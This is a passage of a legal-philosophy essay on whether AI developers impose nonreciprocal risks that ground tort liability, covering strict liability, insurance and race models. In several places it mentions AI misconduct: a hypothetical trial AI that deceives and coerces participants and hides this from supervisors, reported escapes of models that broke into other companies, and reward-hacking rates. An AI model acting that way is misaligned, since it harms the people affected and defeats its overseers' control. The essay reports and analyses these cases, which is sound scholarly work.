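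In some cases, these considerations seem to matter more than reciprocity. Suppose a volunteer pilot carries medicine to a remote household at its request and, despite taking every care, crashes into its barn. The household poses no risk to him, so under Fletcher's rule he must pay for the barn. That seems harsh, since he made the flight only for the household's benefit. Or suppose a man builds a glasshouse at the end of a runway, though he had an equally good site a mile away. He endangers no pilots, but he could have avoided the risk without giving anything up, and his claim seems weaker than that of a family who lived there before the runway was built.

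A defender of reciprocity can accept the verdict on the volunteer but question the reason for it. If the pilot had come unasked, the household would have benefited just as much from the medicine, but it would be harder to justify making them bear the loss of the barn. Their request may therefore matter more than the benefit. The two principles can also conflict, since the household gained the most from the flight, while the pilot could perhaps have avoided the crash most easily by staying at home. In Fornaroli's account of the book, the duty to compensate falls on the party who is both the main beneficiary and the cheapest avoider, which doesn't settle who should compensate when these are different people. Fornaroli also wonders why Slavny doesn't add a principle based on ability to pay.

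A deeper problem with avoidability is that it presupposes a view of what people are entitled to keep. Moving might be cheaper for a family under a flight path than changing routes would be for the airline. If the loss always fell on whoever could have avoided it more cheaply, the airline could make the family responsible for the loss, if they stayed, just by starting to fly over their home. Slavny's reference to reasonable cost blocks this result if giving up a home is too much to ask. But deciding how much people must give up to stay safe is very close to deciding how much security they are entitled to, and Fletcher's equal-security principle was an answer to that question.

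In his Jotwell review (2025), Keating admires the book but warns that thought experiments count against a legal rule only if they pick out the moral considerations relevant to that rule. The volunteer pilot case is a good test of whether reciprocity is the only thing that matters in morality, but a less good test of a rule for airlines. In the flooded mine case, Rylands built the reservoir for his own benefit, could have done without it, and imposed a one-sided risk on the miners, so benefit, avoidability and reciprocity all favour making him pay. Slavny's critique is convincing against reciprocity as a complete theory, but reciprocity remains one consideration among several.

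### Whether exposure alone is a wrong

Hurd has a moral objection that applies even if everyone could agree on how to compare risks. She reads Fletcher as concerned with unjust enrichment, or unfair gain at another's expense. In the dock case, the captain saved his ship by letting it damage the dock. But an airline gains nothing from crashing into a house. If it gains unfairly, it does so by flying over the house every day without crashing. It would then seem to owe money for the exposure, whether or not an accident happens. She concludes that on Fletcher's logic people should pay a tax on the risks they impose instead of damages for the harms they cause.

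On Hurd's reading, the reservoir owner in the earlier example should pay the mine owner the expected harm of $1,000 every year, while tort law makes him pay nothing until the reservoir bursts and then $1 million. The two schemes cost him the same on average, but the second works without anyone knowing the exact chance of a flood. Hurd thinks such practical reasons for waiting are weak, because the law already punishes reckless driving without waiting for a crash. But recognising reckless driving is much easier than putting a yearly price on it, so Fletcher has a reasonable answer about timing.

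He still has to explain what is wrong with the exposure. Hurd imagines someone standing under a heavy safe that hangs over the pavement. The safe never falls, and the person never finds out. She argues that the safe has not made this person's life any worse, and that someone who does no harm does no wrong. Whoever hung the safe may deserve blame, and the criminal law may punish them, but they have not wronged the passer-by, and tort law exists to put wrongs right.

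A standard example makes Hurd's conclusion harder to accept. A friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun doesn't fire, and you never learn what he did. She can call the friend culpable, but she has to deny that he wronged you in particular. Many people would say that you, and not just society, have a complaint against him.

John Oberdiek explains the complaint in terms of autonomy. As Maheshwari and Nyholm describe his view, imposing a risk is like laying death traps in someone's path. Even if the person never steps on one, they have fewer safe paths, and an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), Oberdiek measures risks by the evidence that a reasonable person would use. That answers Hurd's question about whose knowledge should count, but the evidence might suggest a trap where there is none, and a person who walks down that path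 unaware of that evidence has lost nothing. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* likewise rejects his claim that risks understood in this way are harmful.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, also finds it implausible that risk is harmful in itself, and argues that it harms people only through its consequences, such as distress. The residents of Chandler could suffer such harm because they knew about the cars, but the sleeping friend could not. Domination better explains why he was wronged. For a moment his life depended entirely on what someone else felt like doing, which gives him reason to object even if the risk caused him no distress and disrupted none of his plans. So exposing someone to a risk can wrong them without making their life go any worse.

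But if every exposure were a wrong, the teacher would wrong everyone he passed on his way to work. Smith (2024) reports in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be subjected to risk, but that attempts to say what it involves lead to notorious puzzles. Reciprocity and Hansson's condition could each help by identifying risks that people have to accept from one another.

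Jeremy Waldron's example of two negligent people, Fate and Fortune, helps distinguish being wronged from having a claim to damages. Fate seriously injures someone, while Fortune injures nobody. Waldron and Keating say that the two acted alike and Fate was merely unlucky, but Ripstein says that they did quite different things. Papayannis agrees with Ripstein, though he allows that Fortune may have wronged the people he endangered, but not in a way that would entitle them to sue. Fletcher could treat the safe the same way. A passer-by who walks under it unharmed has no claim to damages, even if its owner wronged her. If it falls on her, she has a claim because he exposed her to a danger that she did not impose on him.

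## Whether a one-sided risk is wrong or only calls for compensation

Whether the owner of the safe was allowed to hang it over the pavement is a separate question from whether he owes compensation when it falls. Fletcher writes that the right to equal security does not entitle people to a court order stopping a nonreciprocal risk, or to have whoever creates it punished, because society may need some people to bear more than their share of risk. He treats compensation as a "surrogate" for the security they lose, so in his view flights over houses may continue.

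Fletcher does think that people should not take some risks. In one case he discusses, a man honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug away from the shore. He did not know that the tug's captain was expecting a signal to guide him in, and the tug ran aground. Fletcher writes that if courts could act instantly, one would have wanted them to forbid the honking. But he calls that risk unreasonable, unlike most risks that strict liability covers. Showing that a risk is nonreciprocal is therefore not enough to show that taking it was wrong.

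### The missing premise

The reservoir owner in the earlier example could flood his neighbour's mine and pay $1 million for the damage. Suppose instead that his reservoir stands above a village of 200 people, who would all drown if it burst, and that he has only $50,000. Their heirs would have a claim against him but could collect only $250 for each death. If his willingness to pay is what entitles him to endanger people who pose no danger to him, he seems to have lost that entitlement.

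That conclusion needs a premise that Fletcher does not supply, such as:

*It is impermissible to impose a nonreciprocal risk on people whom nobody could adequately compensate for the harm.*

The premise forbids far too much, though it has some appeal, since a substitute for security is worth little to people who will never receive it. Careful drivers and pilots can still kill bystanders, and no payment compensates the dead, so the premise would rule out most driving and flying. Fletcher also accepts that the victims of an excused injurer will go uncompensated, though he suggests that they might have priority in a public insurance scheme. A plausible version of the premise would need a threshold for how serious a risk must be before the lack of compensation makes it impermissible.

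In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people may not violate one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that full compensation only leaves the victim no worse off, so the violator keeps the whole gain, while someone who had to ask permission first would have to share it. Another is that allowing such acts would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm for a fixed fee, you would worry even if you were sure of being paid, and people who worried but were never attacked would have nobody to claim from. Nozick thinks this fear is a reason to prohibit such acts instead of putting a price on them.

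He finds risk harder. A right not to be killed does not determine how small a chance of killing someone is acceptable, and banning every act that might kill would end mining and railways. He considers allowing risky acts only by people who can pay for any harm, themselves or through insurance. He adds that whoever stops a person from doing something ordinary and important must compensate that person for the disadvantage. Those who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, for instance, should help pay for other transport, since that person might never have hurt anyone.

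Neither idea fully explains what is wrong with the reservoir above the village. If the villagers don't know that it could burst, they are not afraid. A rule about ability to pay would stop a poor owner but let a billionaire keep the same reservoir, even though a burst would kill the villagers in either case.

Keating's work on irreparable injury deals with this better. He argues that people have a stronger duty to avoid killing or maiming others than to pay for it afterwards, because money cannot give back what the victim lost. He finds two standards in American safety statutes that require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would. The safety standard requires people to reduce the risk of devastating injury until it is no longer significant. The feasibility standard requires them to reduce a significant risk as far as they can without making the activity unviable, which suits activities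 that are worth keeping but that nobody can make fully safe. If the reservoir is an ornamental lake, the owner should make it safe or drain it, but if it is the region's only water supply, he should strengthen it as far as he can without ending the supply.

A more plausible premise is that no one may impose a significant nonreciprocal risk of irreparable harm unless the activity is important enough to keep and they have reduced the risk as far as is feasible. This allows careful driving and flying but not the ornamental lake. A follower of Fletcher might dislike two of its consequences. First, someone has to judge how important the activity is, which brings back the social benefits that Fletcher wanted courts to ignore. Second, most of the argument would apply equally to two villages with weak dams above each other, so it depends more on the harm being irreparable than on the risk being one-sided.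 The one-sidedness matters mainly because the owner can't reply that the villagers do the same to him.

### Harms too large to pay for

Compensation could fail even more completely after an AI catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction and that a lesser disaster might leave no working courts. Even if courts survived, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance coverage.

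Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and A the value of everything the developer owns. The developer cannot pay more than it owns, so

expected harm = p × L

expected payment = p × (L or A, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion. The victims bear the other $90 billion. If the loss were $20 trillion, the expected harm would double, but the developer's expected payment would stay the same.

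Economists call it the judgment-proof problem when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal services. Many of them are young and have little money, so even harm well short of a catastrophe can exceed what they are able to pay.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation. A strictly liable developer that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller, while a developer facing a negligence claim might avoid liability by taking reasonable care. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The costs and probabilities below are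 his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment if liable | Developer's total cost if liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
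| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer minimizes its expected costs by adopting the basic measures. If a court would treat the advanced measures as reasonable care, negligence gives the developer reason to adopt those instead, because it can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But Ramakrishnan also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, and on these figures the incentive is too weak. Even a developer that takes no precautions expects to pay only $100 million, so it can't save money by spending $200 million on the comprehensive measures. If courts required them, the developer would still minimize its expected costs by adopting the basic measures and risking bankruptcy.

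Liability can make a developer more dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused a harm large enough to ruin it but has not yet lost in court. It may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since if they go wrong it loses only what it was going to lose anyway. He worries that an AI company in this position would race even faster.

### Charging for the risk

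Hurd thought Fletcher's reasoning implied a charge on risks. Such a charge would suit the developer in the illustration better than it suited the reservoir owner. The developer could pay $100 billion, a tenth of its worth, for taking the risk, but it could never pay $10 trillion for the harm. But someone would have to estimate the 1% chance of that harm, and two competent experts might give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

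Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting a similar charge after near misses. If a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each an extra $20 million.

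The $2 billion is the right amount only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. Developers whose systems never have a visible near miss pay nothing, so the ones that do have to pay more. If q is the chance that a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit before any catastrophe, then

punitive damages needed = expected harm ÷ q

The $1 trillion developer, whose expected harm is $100 billion, would owe $200 billion in damages if q is 50%. If q is 5%, it would owe $2 trillion, which it could not pay. Weil recognises this limit. He says punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but that 10 would probably be too few. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might give no warning.

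Existing law would also have to change. As Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

The proposal makes sense as deterrence, since the developer pays for the risk it creates, but it is odd as compensation. Each trial participant would receive 200 times their own loss because of a danger to everyone else, who would receive nothing. If the aim were to compensate people for lost security, as Fletcher's theory suggests, the money should go to everyone exposed.

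### Strict liability for AI developers

Weil also wants developers to be strictly liable for ordinary AI harms. Under negligence law, he argues, a developer that completes all the standard safety tests is unlikely to have to pay if someone gets around its safeguards and runs a massive scam, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent better safeguards. Weil compares frontier AI to blasting and keeping a tiger, both of which Fletcher would recognise as nonreciprocal risks. But Weil favours strict liability because he thinks developers take too many risks when other people bear the harm. That reasoning would apply even if the victims endangered the developers equally, in which case Fletcher would deny the victims a claim.

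The law professor Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI already meet the courts' test for abnormally dangerous activities. She uses the six-factor test from the second *Restatement*, which includes how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and how common the activity is. She applies it to a healthcare tool that chose patients for extra care and favoured White patients over Black ones. The example is surprising because the tool is widely used and has little in common with dynamite. For AI, she would remove two factors from the test: how common the activity is and whether it suits its location.

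Henson mainly wants to compensate victims quickly without crushing the industry. Her model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and to share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a limit. After a sufficiently serious accident, victims need to prove only that it caused their losses. Henson's approach is closer to Fletcher's concern for the victim than Weil's proposal is, but a limit on liability cuts off compensation in the largest disasters, when it matters most. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves. He thinks a limit makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

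Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harms their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for the theft, and so might make the model worse at teaching everyone else. Weil's answer is to subsidise the beneficial uses. But a general grant would not change what the model does when someone asks about the safe dose of a medicine, because the developer could still avoid liability by having the model refuse. Ramakrishnan is right that a subsidy would have to be implausibly precise to correct this.

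His argument is weaker against strict liability for a short list of catastrophic capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. He replies that the boundaries are hard to draw. If the list includes cyberattacks on power grids, should it also include finding flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? He thinks any sensible answer depends on weighing the dangers against the benefits, which courts do more openly under negligence. But legislators often set rough cutoffs where risk increases gradually, as with speed limits. His better point is that a dangerous capability may also help people defend themselves. For example, releasing a model that can find security flaws may enable some attacks but prevent more.

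Ramakrishnan also disagrees with Weil about what negligence covers. By his account, Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. He cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, that if cricket cannot be played somewhere without substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all." American courts have also accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that nobody should take.

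A court that finds a developer negligent for releasing a model is saying that the developer should not have released it. Under strict liability, a court can order the same payment without criticising the decision. Strict liability is therefore better for victims who cannot prove fault, but it implies less about whether the release was wrong.

Ramakrishnan concentrates on preventing harm and providing benefits, although he believes that justice between injurer and victim is at the core of tort law. One of his reasons is that the harm at stake in a biological catastrophe may outweigh questions of justice between the parties to a lawsuit. Another is that both law and ordinary morality are divided over when justice favours strict liability. The first reason is less persuasive than it looks, because a risk to a million people also gives each of them grounds to complain that it was unfair. The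 second is reasonable, and the disagreements among Fletcher, Keating and Ripstein support it.

Other opponents worry more about innovation in general. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) presents and answers Kevin Frazier's argument that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. This argument is about whether liability does more good than harm, and it gives no reason why an injured person should bear the loss.

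Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that ordinary negligence was the only form of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. A California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously, and another allows people to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Laws in California and New York also require frontier developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. These cases and statutes do little to settle whether a developer may endanger the public at large, because the chatbot lawsuits concern harm to users and the people around them, and none of the statutes makes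 developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

### Insurance as permission

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a model only if it could afford a policy or raise enough capital from investors to cover the losses itself. This is very close to the rule Nozick considered, because a developer that could not pay for the harm would not be allowed to take the risk. The requirement would also make an insurance company examine the model before anyone got hurt.

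The effect of the insurance rule depends heavily on how much cover the law requires. A $1 trillion policy leaves most of a $10 trillion loss uninsured, and the premium would not reflect the uninsured part. If the law required the full $10 trillion, probably no insurer could offer it, and the rule would become a ban. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it distinguishes these harms from catastrophic risks. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, it favours capped strict liability that falls on the developer alone.

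Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this and argues that insurance determines who pays, while a separate account is needed of who is responsible and why. A separate account is also needed of whether a developer may impose the risk at all, because full insurance shows that the developer can pay for property damage, but no payment can bring back people who are killed.

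Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main safeguard, partly because the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own risks. A study showing that a model is dangerous can become evidence against the company that ran it. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they have. Keating's standards of safety and feasibility would suit such a system, because a regulator can apply them before anyone is killed. The regulator could then refuse to permit a release even if the developer could pay every claim.

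## Whether competing AI developers impose reciprocal risks on one another

If one company's AI system caused a catastrophe, its rivals' employees would be among the victims. On Fletcher's account, their claim to compensation would depend on how much risk they had imposed in return.

### What rivals can do to each other

The most serious risk one frontier developer can impose on another is a catastrophe that affects everyone. A model that helps someone release a lethal virus, or that escapes its developer's control, would endanger a rival's engineers as much as anyone else. A developer's systems could also damage a rival's. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have already escaped internal testing and broken into other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and a future break-in could hit a competitor. Finally, a developer that rushes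 pressures the others to cut corners.

Losing customers to a rival developer is not a risk of the relevant kind, because Fletcher's principle concerns security from injury. A baker who goes out of business because a better bakery opens across the street never had a right to his customers' money, and courts generally refuse damages for losses from fair competition. If lost sales counted, a reckless developer could treat the risk that it kills a rival's staff as offset by the risk that the rival undersells it. Destroying a rival's property would count, as when a baker burns down a competitor's shop or a developer's model wipes a rival's servers.

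### How a race makes everyone less careful

Competition for customers still affects how dangerous developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

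In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is what they call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so

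expected gain = ε × s × e ÷ μ

But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous:

expected loss = ε ÷ n

The two are equal when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The formula explains why more teams can raise the danger. In a crowded race, a team probably won't win with its present precautions, so it has little to lose by making its own victory riskier.

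Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut their precautions because they have little chance otherwise. If everyone's capabilities are public, the race is between the top two teams. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety, and losing is worth s × (1 − e). The second team gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. When e is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

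These are the chances of disaster from their formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by taking risks. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

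In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up or slow down as they watch each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, with firms holding back to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. Real developers can respond to each other many times, so this result about information is more relevant to them than Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result.

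But sharing a danger does not always make rivals careful. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision, and the fear of being beaten dominates.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis, separates the commercial prize from the hazard. When one of three equal labs speeds up, it adds to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' stakes, but it counts only its own stake. In Gan's scenario, racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another scenario, and Gan doesn't offer these numbers as estimates. Removing the contest for the prize, while each lab still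 ignores the harm to the others, closes more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities, or 69% of the gap if the starting chance is 25%. So even if losing the prize doesn't count as a harm that rivals impose on one another, the wish to avoid losing it could produce much of the catastrophic risk that they do impose.

Treating competitive pressure as a further risk that rivals impose on one another would count the same danger twice. If developer A's hurry leads developer B to drop a safety test, the extra danger comes from B's system and already counts as part of the risk B imposes. B also chose to drop the test, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is even in the racer's own interest. Pressure does matter when it runs mostly one way. If a third developer sets the pace and A and B only follow, that developer is arguably also responsible for part of the danger from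 their systems.

### Three developers and a member of the public

Suppose developers A and B each add 0.5% a year to everyone's chance of death, developer C adds 2%, and a member of the public adds practically nothing. These figures are invented. The last column compares only the two parties in each row.

| The two parties | Risk from the first to the second | Risk from the second to the first | Verdict |
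| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.5% | 0.5% | Reciprocal |
| C and A | 2% | 0.5% | Nonreciprocal |
| C and B | 2% | 0.5% | Nonreciprocal |
| A and a member of the public | 0.5% | Practically 0% | Nonreciprocal |
| C and a member of the public | 2% | Practically 0% | Nonreciprocal |

A and B have no claim against each other, but both have a claim against C, because C imposes four times as much risk on each of them as each imposes on C. C's own staff also face the 2% risk, but that doesn't weaken the claims against C, just as the risk a drunk driver poses to himself doesn't excuse the risk he poses to others.

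Everyone in the example faces a total risk of about 3% a year. If A and B each raised the risk they add to 2%, the risks among the three developers would be reciprocal, but everyone's total risk would rise to about 6%.

### Whether the party is the company or its staff

The table treats a developer as a single party that can both kill and be killed, but a company can't die of a virus. If a rival's model damages a company's servers, the company can sue for the loss, so it is the natural party to compare. If the harm is death, the claims belong to the people who die or their families.

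Suppose A and B each employ 5,000 people. An average employee of A contributes a five-thousandth of A's 0.5% risk, or 0.0001%. That is reciprocal with what an average employee of B contributes, but B as a whole imposes 5,000 times as much risk on her as she imposes on anyone. Since she would be suing B and not one of its employees, she seems to keep her claim. If all of A's risk were attributed to everyone who works there, even the cook in A's canteen would lose her claim against B because of decisions she had no part in. The argument for reciprocity is much stronger for the chief executives, who decide what their companies train and release.

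Other employees fall in between. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him as writing that both companies are "gambling with our lives". The Center for AI Safety reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier developers have signed an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. Disagreeing with an employer doesn't make one's work less dangerous, so under reciprocity a worried researcher is in the same position as an enthusiastic one doing the same job. Her position would differ only if she changed jobs or if her work made the models safer.

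### Whether developers joined on the same terms

Frontier AI developers share far fewer rules than drivers, who have a common highway code that the police can enforce. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. It does not bind developers that did not sign, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

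Fletcher's comparison does not strictly require common rules, because it depends on the risks people create, not on what they agreed to. A late entrant may have spent years exposed to risks from established developers while endangering nobody. Once its systems are about as dangerous as theirs, the risks are reciprocal, though it could still have a claim for harm it suffered earlier. Its arrival may also make the others less careful, as extra teams usually do in the race model.

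A cautious developer is a harder case for anyone who thinks reciprocity rests on waiver. A driver mostly faces the risk of head-on collisions because she chose to drive. The founders of an AI company would have faced the risk of an AI catastrophe whether or not they started the company, so starting it was not a decision to accept that risk. If they add 0.5% a year, Fletcher's rule still denies them a claim against A and B, because they impose as much risk as they bear. But they keep their claim against C, because they have never imposed a risk close to C's 2%.

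### How different developers' safety practices are

Whether real developers resemble A and B or A and C depends partly on how careful they are. The most detailed recent comparison of their practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

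| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The gap between Anthropic and xAI is large overall, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. The gap is smaller in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because no company did well. This category is also the one closest to the catastrophe that rivals would share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors, so even the more careful companies' practices depend partly on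 what the others do.

These grades do not measure the chance of harm, so xAI is not four times as dangerous as Anthropic just because Anthropic's score is about four times as high. A careful company with a very capable model could impose more risk than a careless one with a weak model, and the Index kept DeepSeek in although it had no model in the top ten when the Institute chose the companies. Companies also control much of the evidence. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and the Institute admits that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

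Newer evidence comes from testing the models themselves. On 1 December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with freely downloadable weights did worst. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also does private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, so it is not fully independent.

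Even within the best group, rates of 0.7% and 9.5% differ by a factor of more than 13. But nobody knows how to convert a rate of cheating on tests into a rate of killing people. The evidence is compatible with roughly equal risks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose practices are fairly similar and whose models are all very capable. It gives much less support to the claim that all nine companies form a community of risk. A developer that wants to deny a rival's claim by calling the risks they impose on each other reciprocal should have to show that they are, and on present evidence few could.

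### What rivals would lose

If A and B do form a community of risk, each gives up its claim against the other for harm from the ordinary risks of frontier development. Suppose a model that A is testing breaks into B's servers and destroys a month of work, although A took the precautions that both companies normally take. B bears the loss, as the teacher did when he broke his leg. If A had skipped those precautions, B could recover.

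Suppose the same model also destroys a hospital's records. The hospital's claim depends on what the hospital and A impose on each other, so neither B's conduct nor an agreement between the developers would affect it. The common rule in Gan's model gives the labs their best joint outcome but leaves out everyone else's losses. Three labs could agree on a pace that was fair among them but still too fast for the hospital's patients.

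## Whether the public imposes comparable risks on AI developers

The hospital whose records developer A's model destroyed has a claim, on Fletcher's account, if A endangers the hospital much more than the hospital endangers A. The same reasoning seems to cover almost everyone who doesn't develop frontier AI:

1. Frontier developers impose a serious risk on members of the public.
2. Members of the public impose no comparable risk on frontier developers.
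3. A risk is nonreciprocal if it is greater in degree than, or different in kind from, whatever risk the person exposed imposes in return.
4. Therefore, frontier developers impose a nonreciprocal risk on members of the public.
5. Someone harmed by a nonreciprocal risk has a claim to compensation from whoever imposed it.
6. Therefore, members of the public have a claim to compensation when that risk harms them.

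This conclusion is about compensation and leaves open whether developers may take the risk at all.

The second premise needs the word "comparable" because everyone endangers everyone else a little. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street could set off events that end in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Nobody could usefully estimate that chance, but it is presumably far smaller than the risk from a company that trains frontier models.

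People can also hurt a developer by suing it, cancelling their subscriptions or voting for strict regulation. Fletcher's principle does not cover these harms, just as it does not cover a sale lost to a rival. It does cover injuries from violence. The residents of Chandler who threw rocks at self-driving cars may have endangered anyone inside, but a neighbour who threw nothing would keep his claim against the developer.

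### Harm so far, and harm that experts expect

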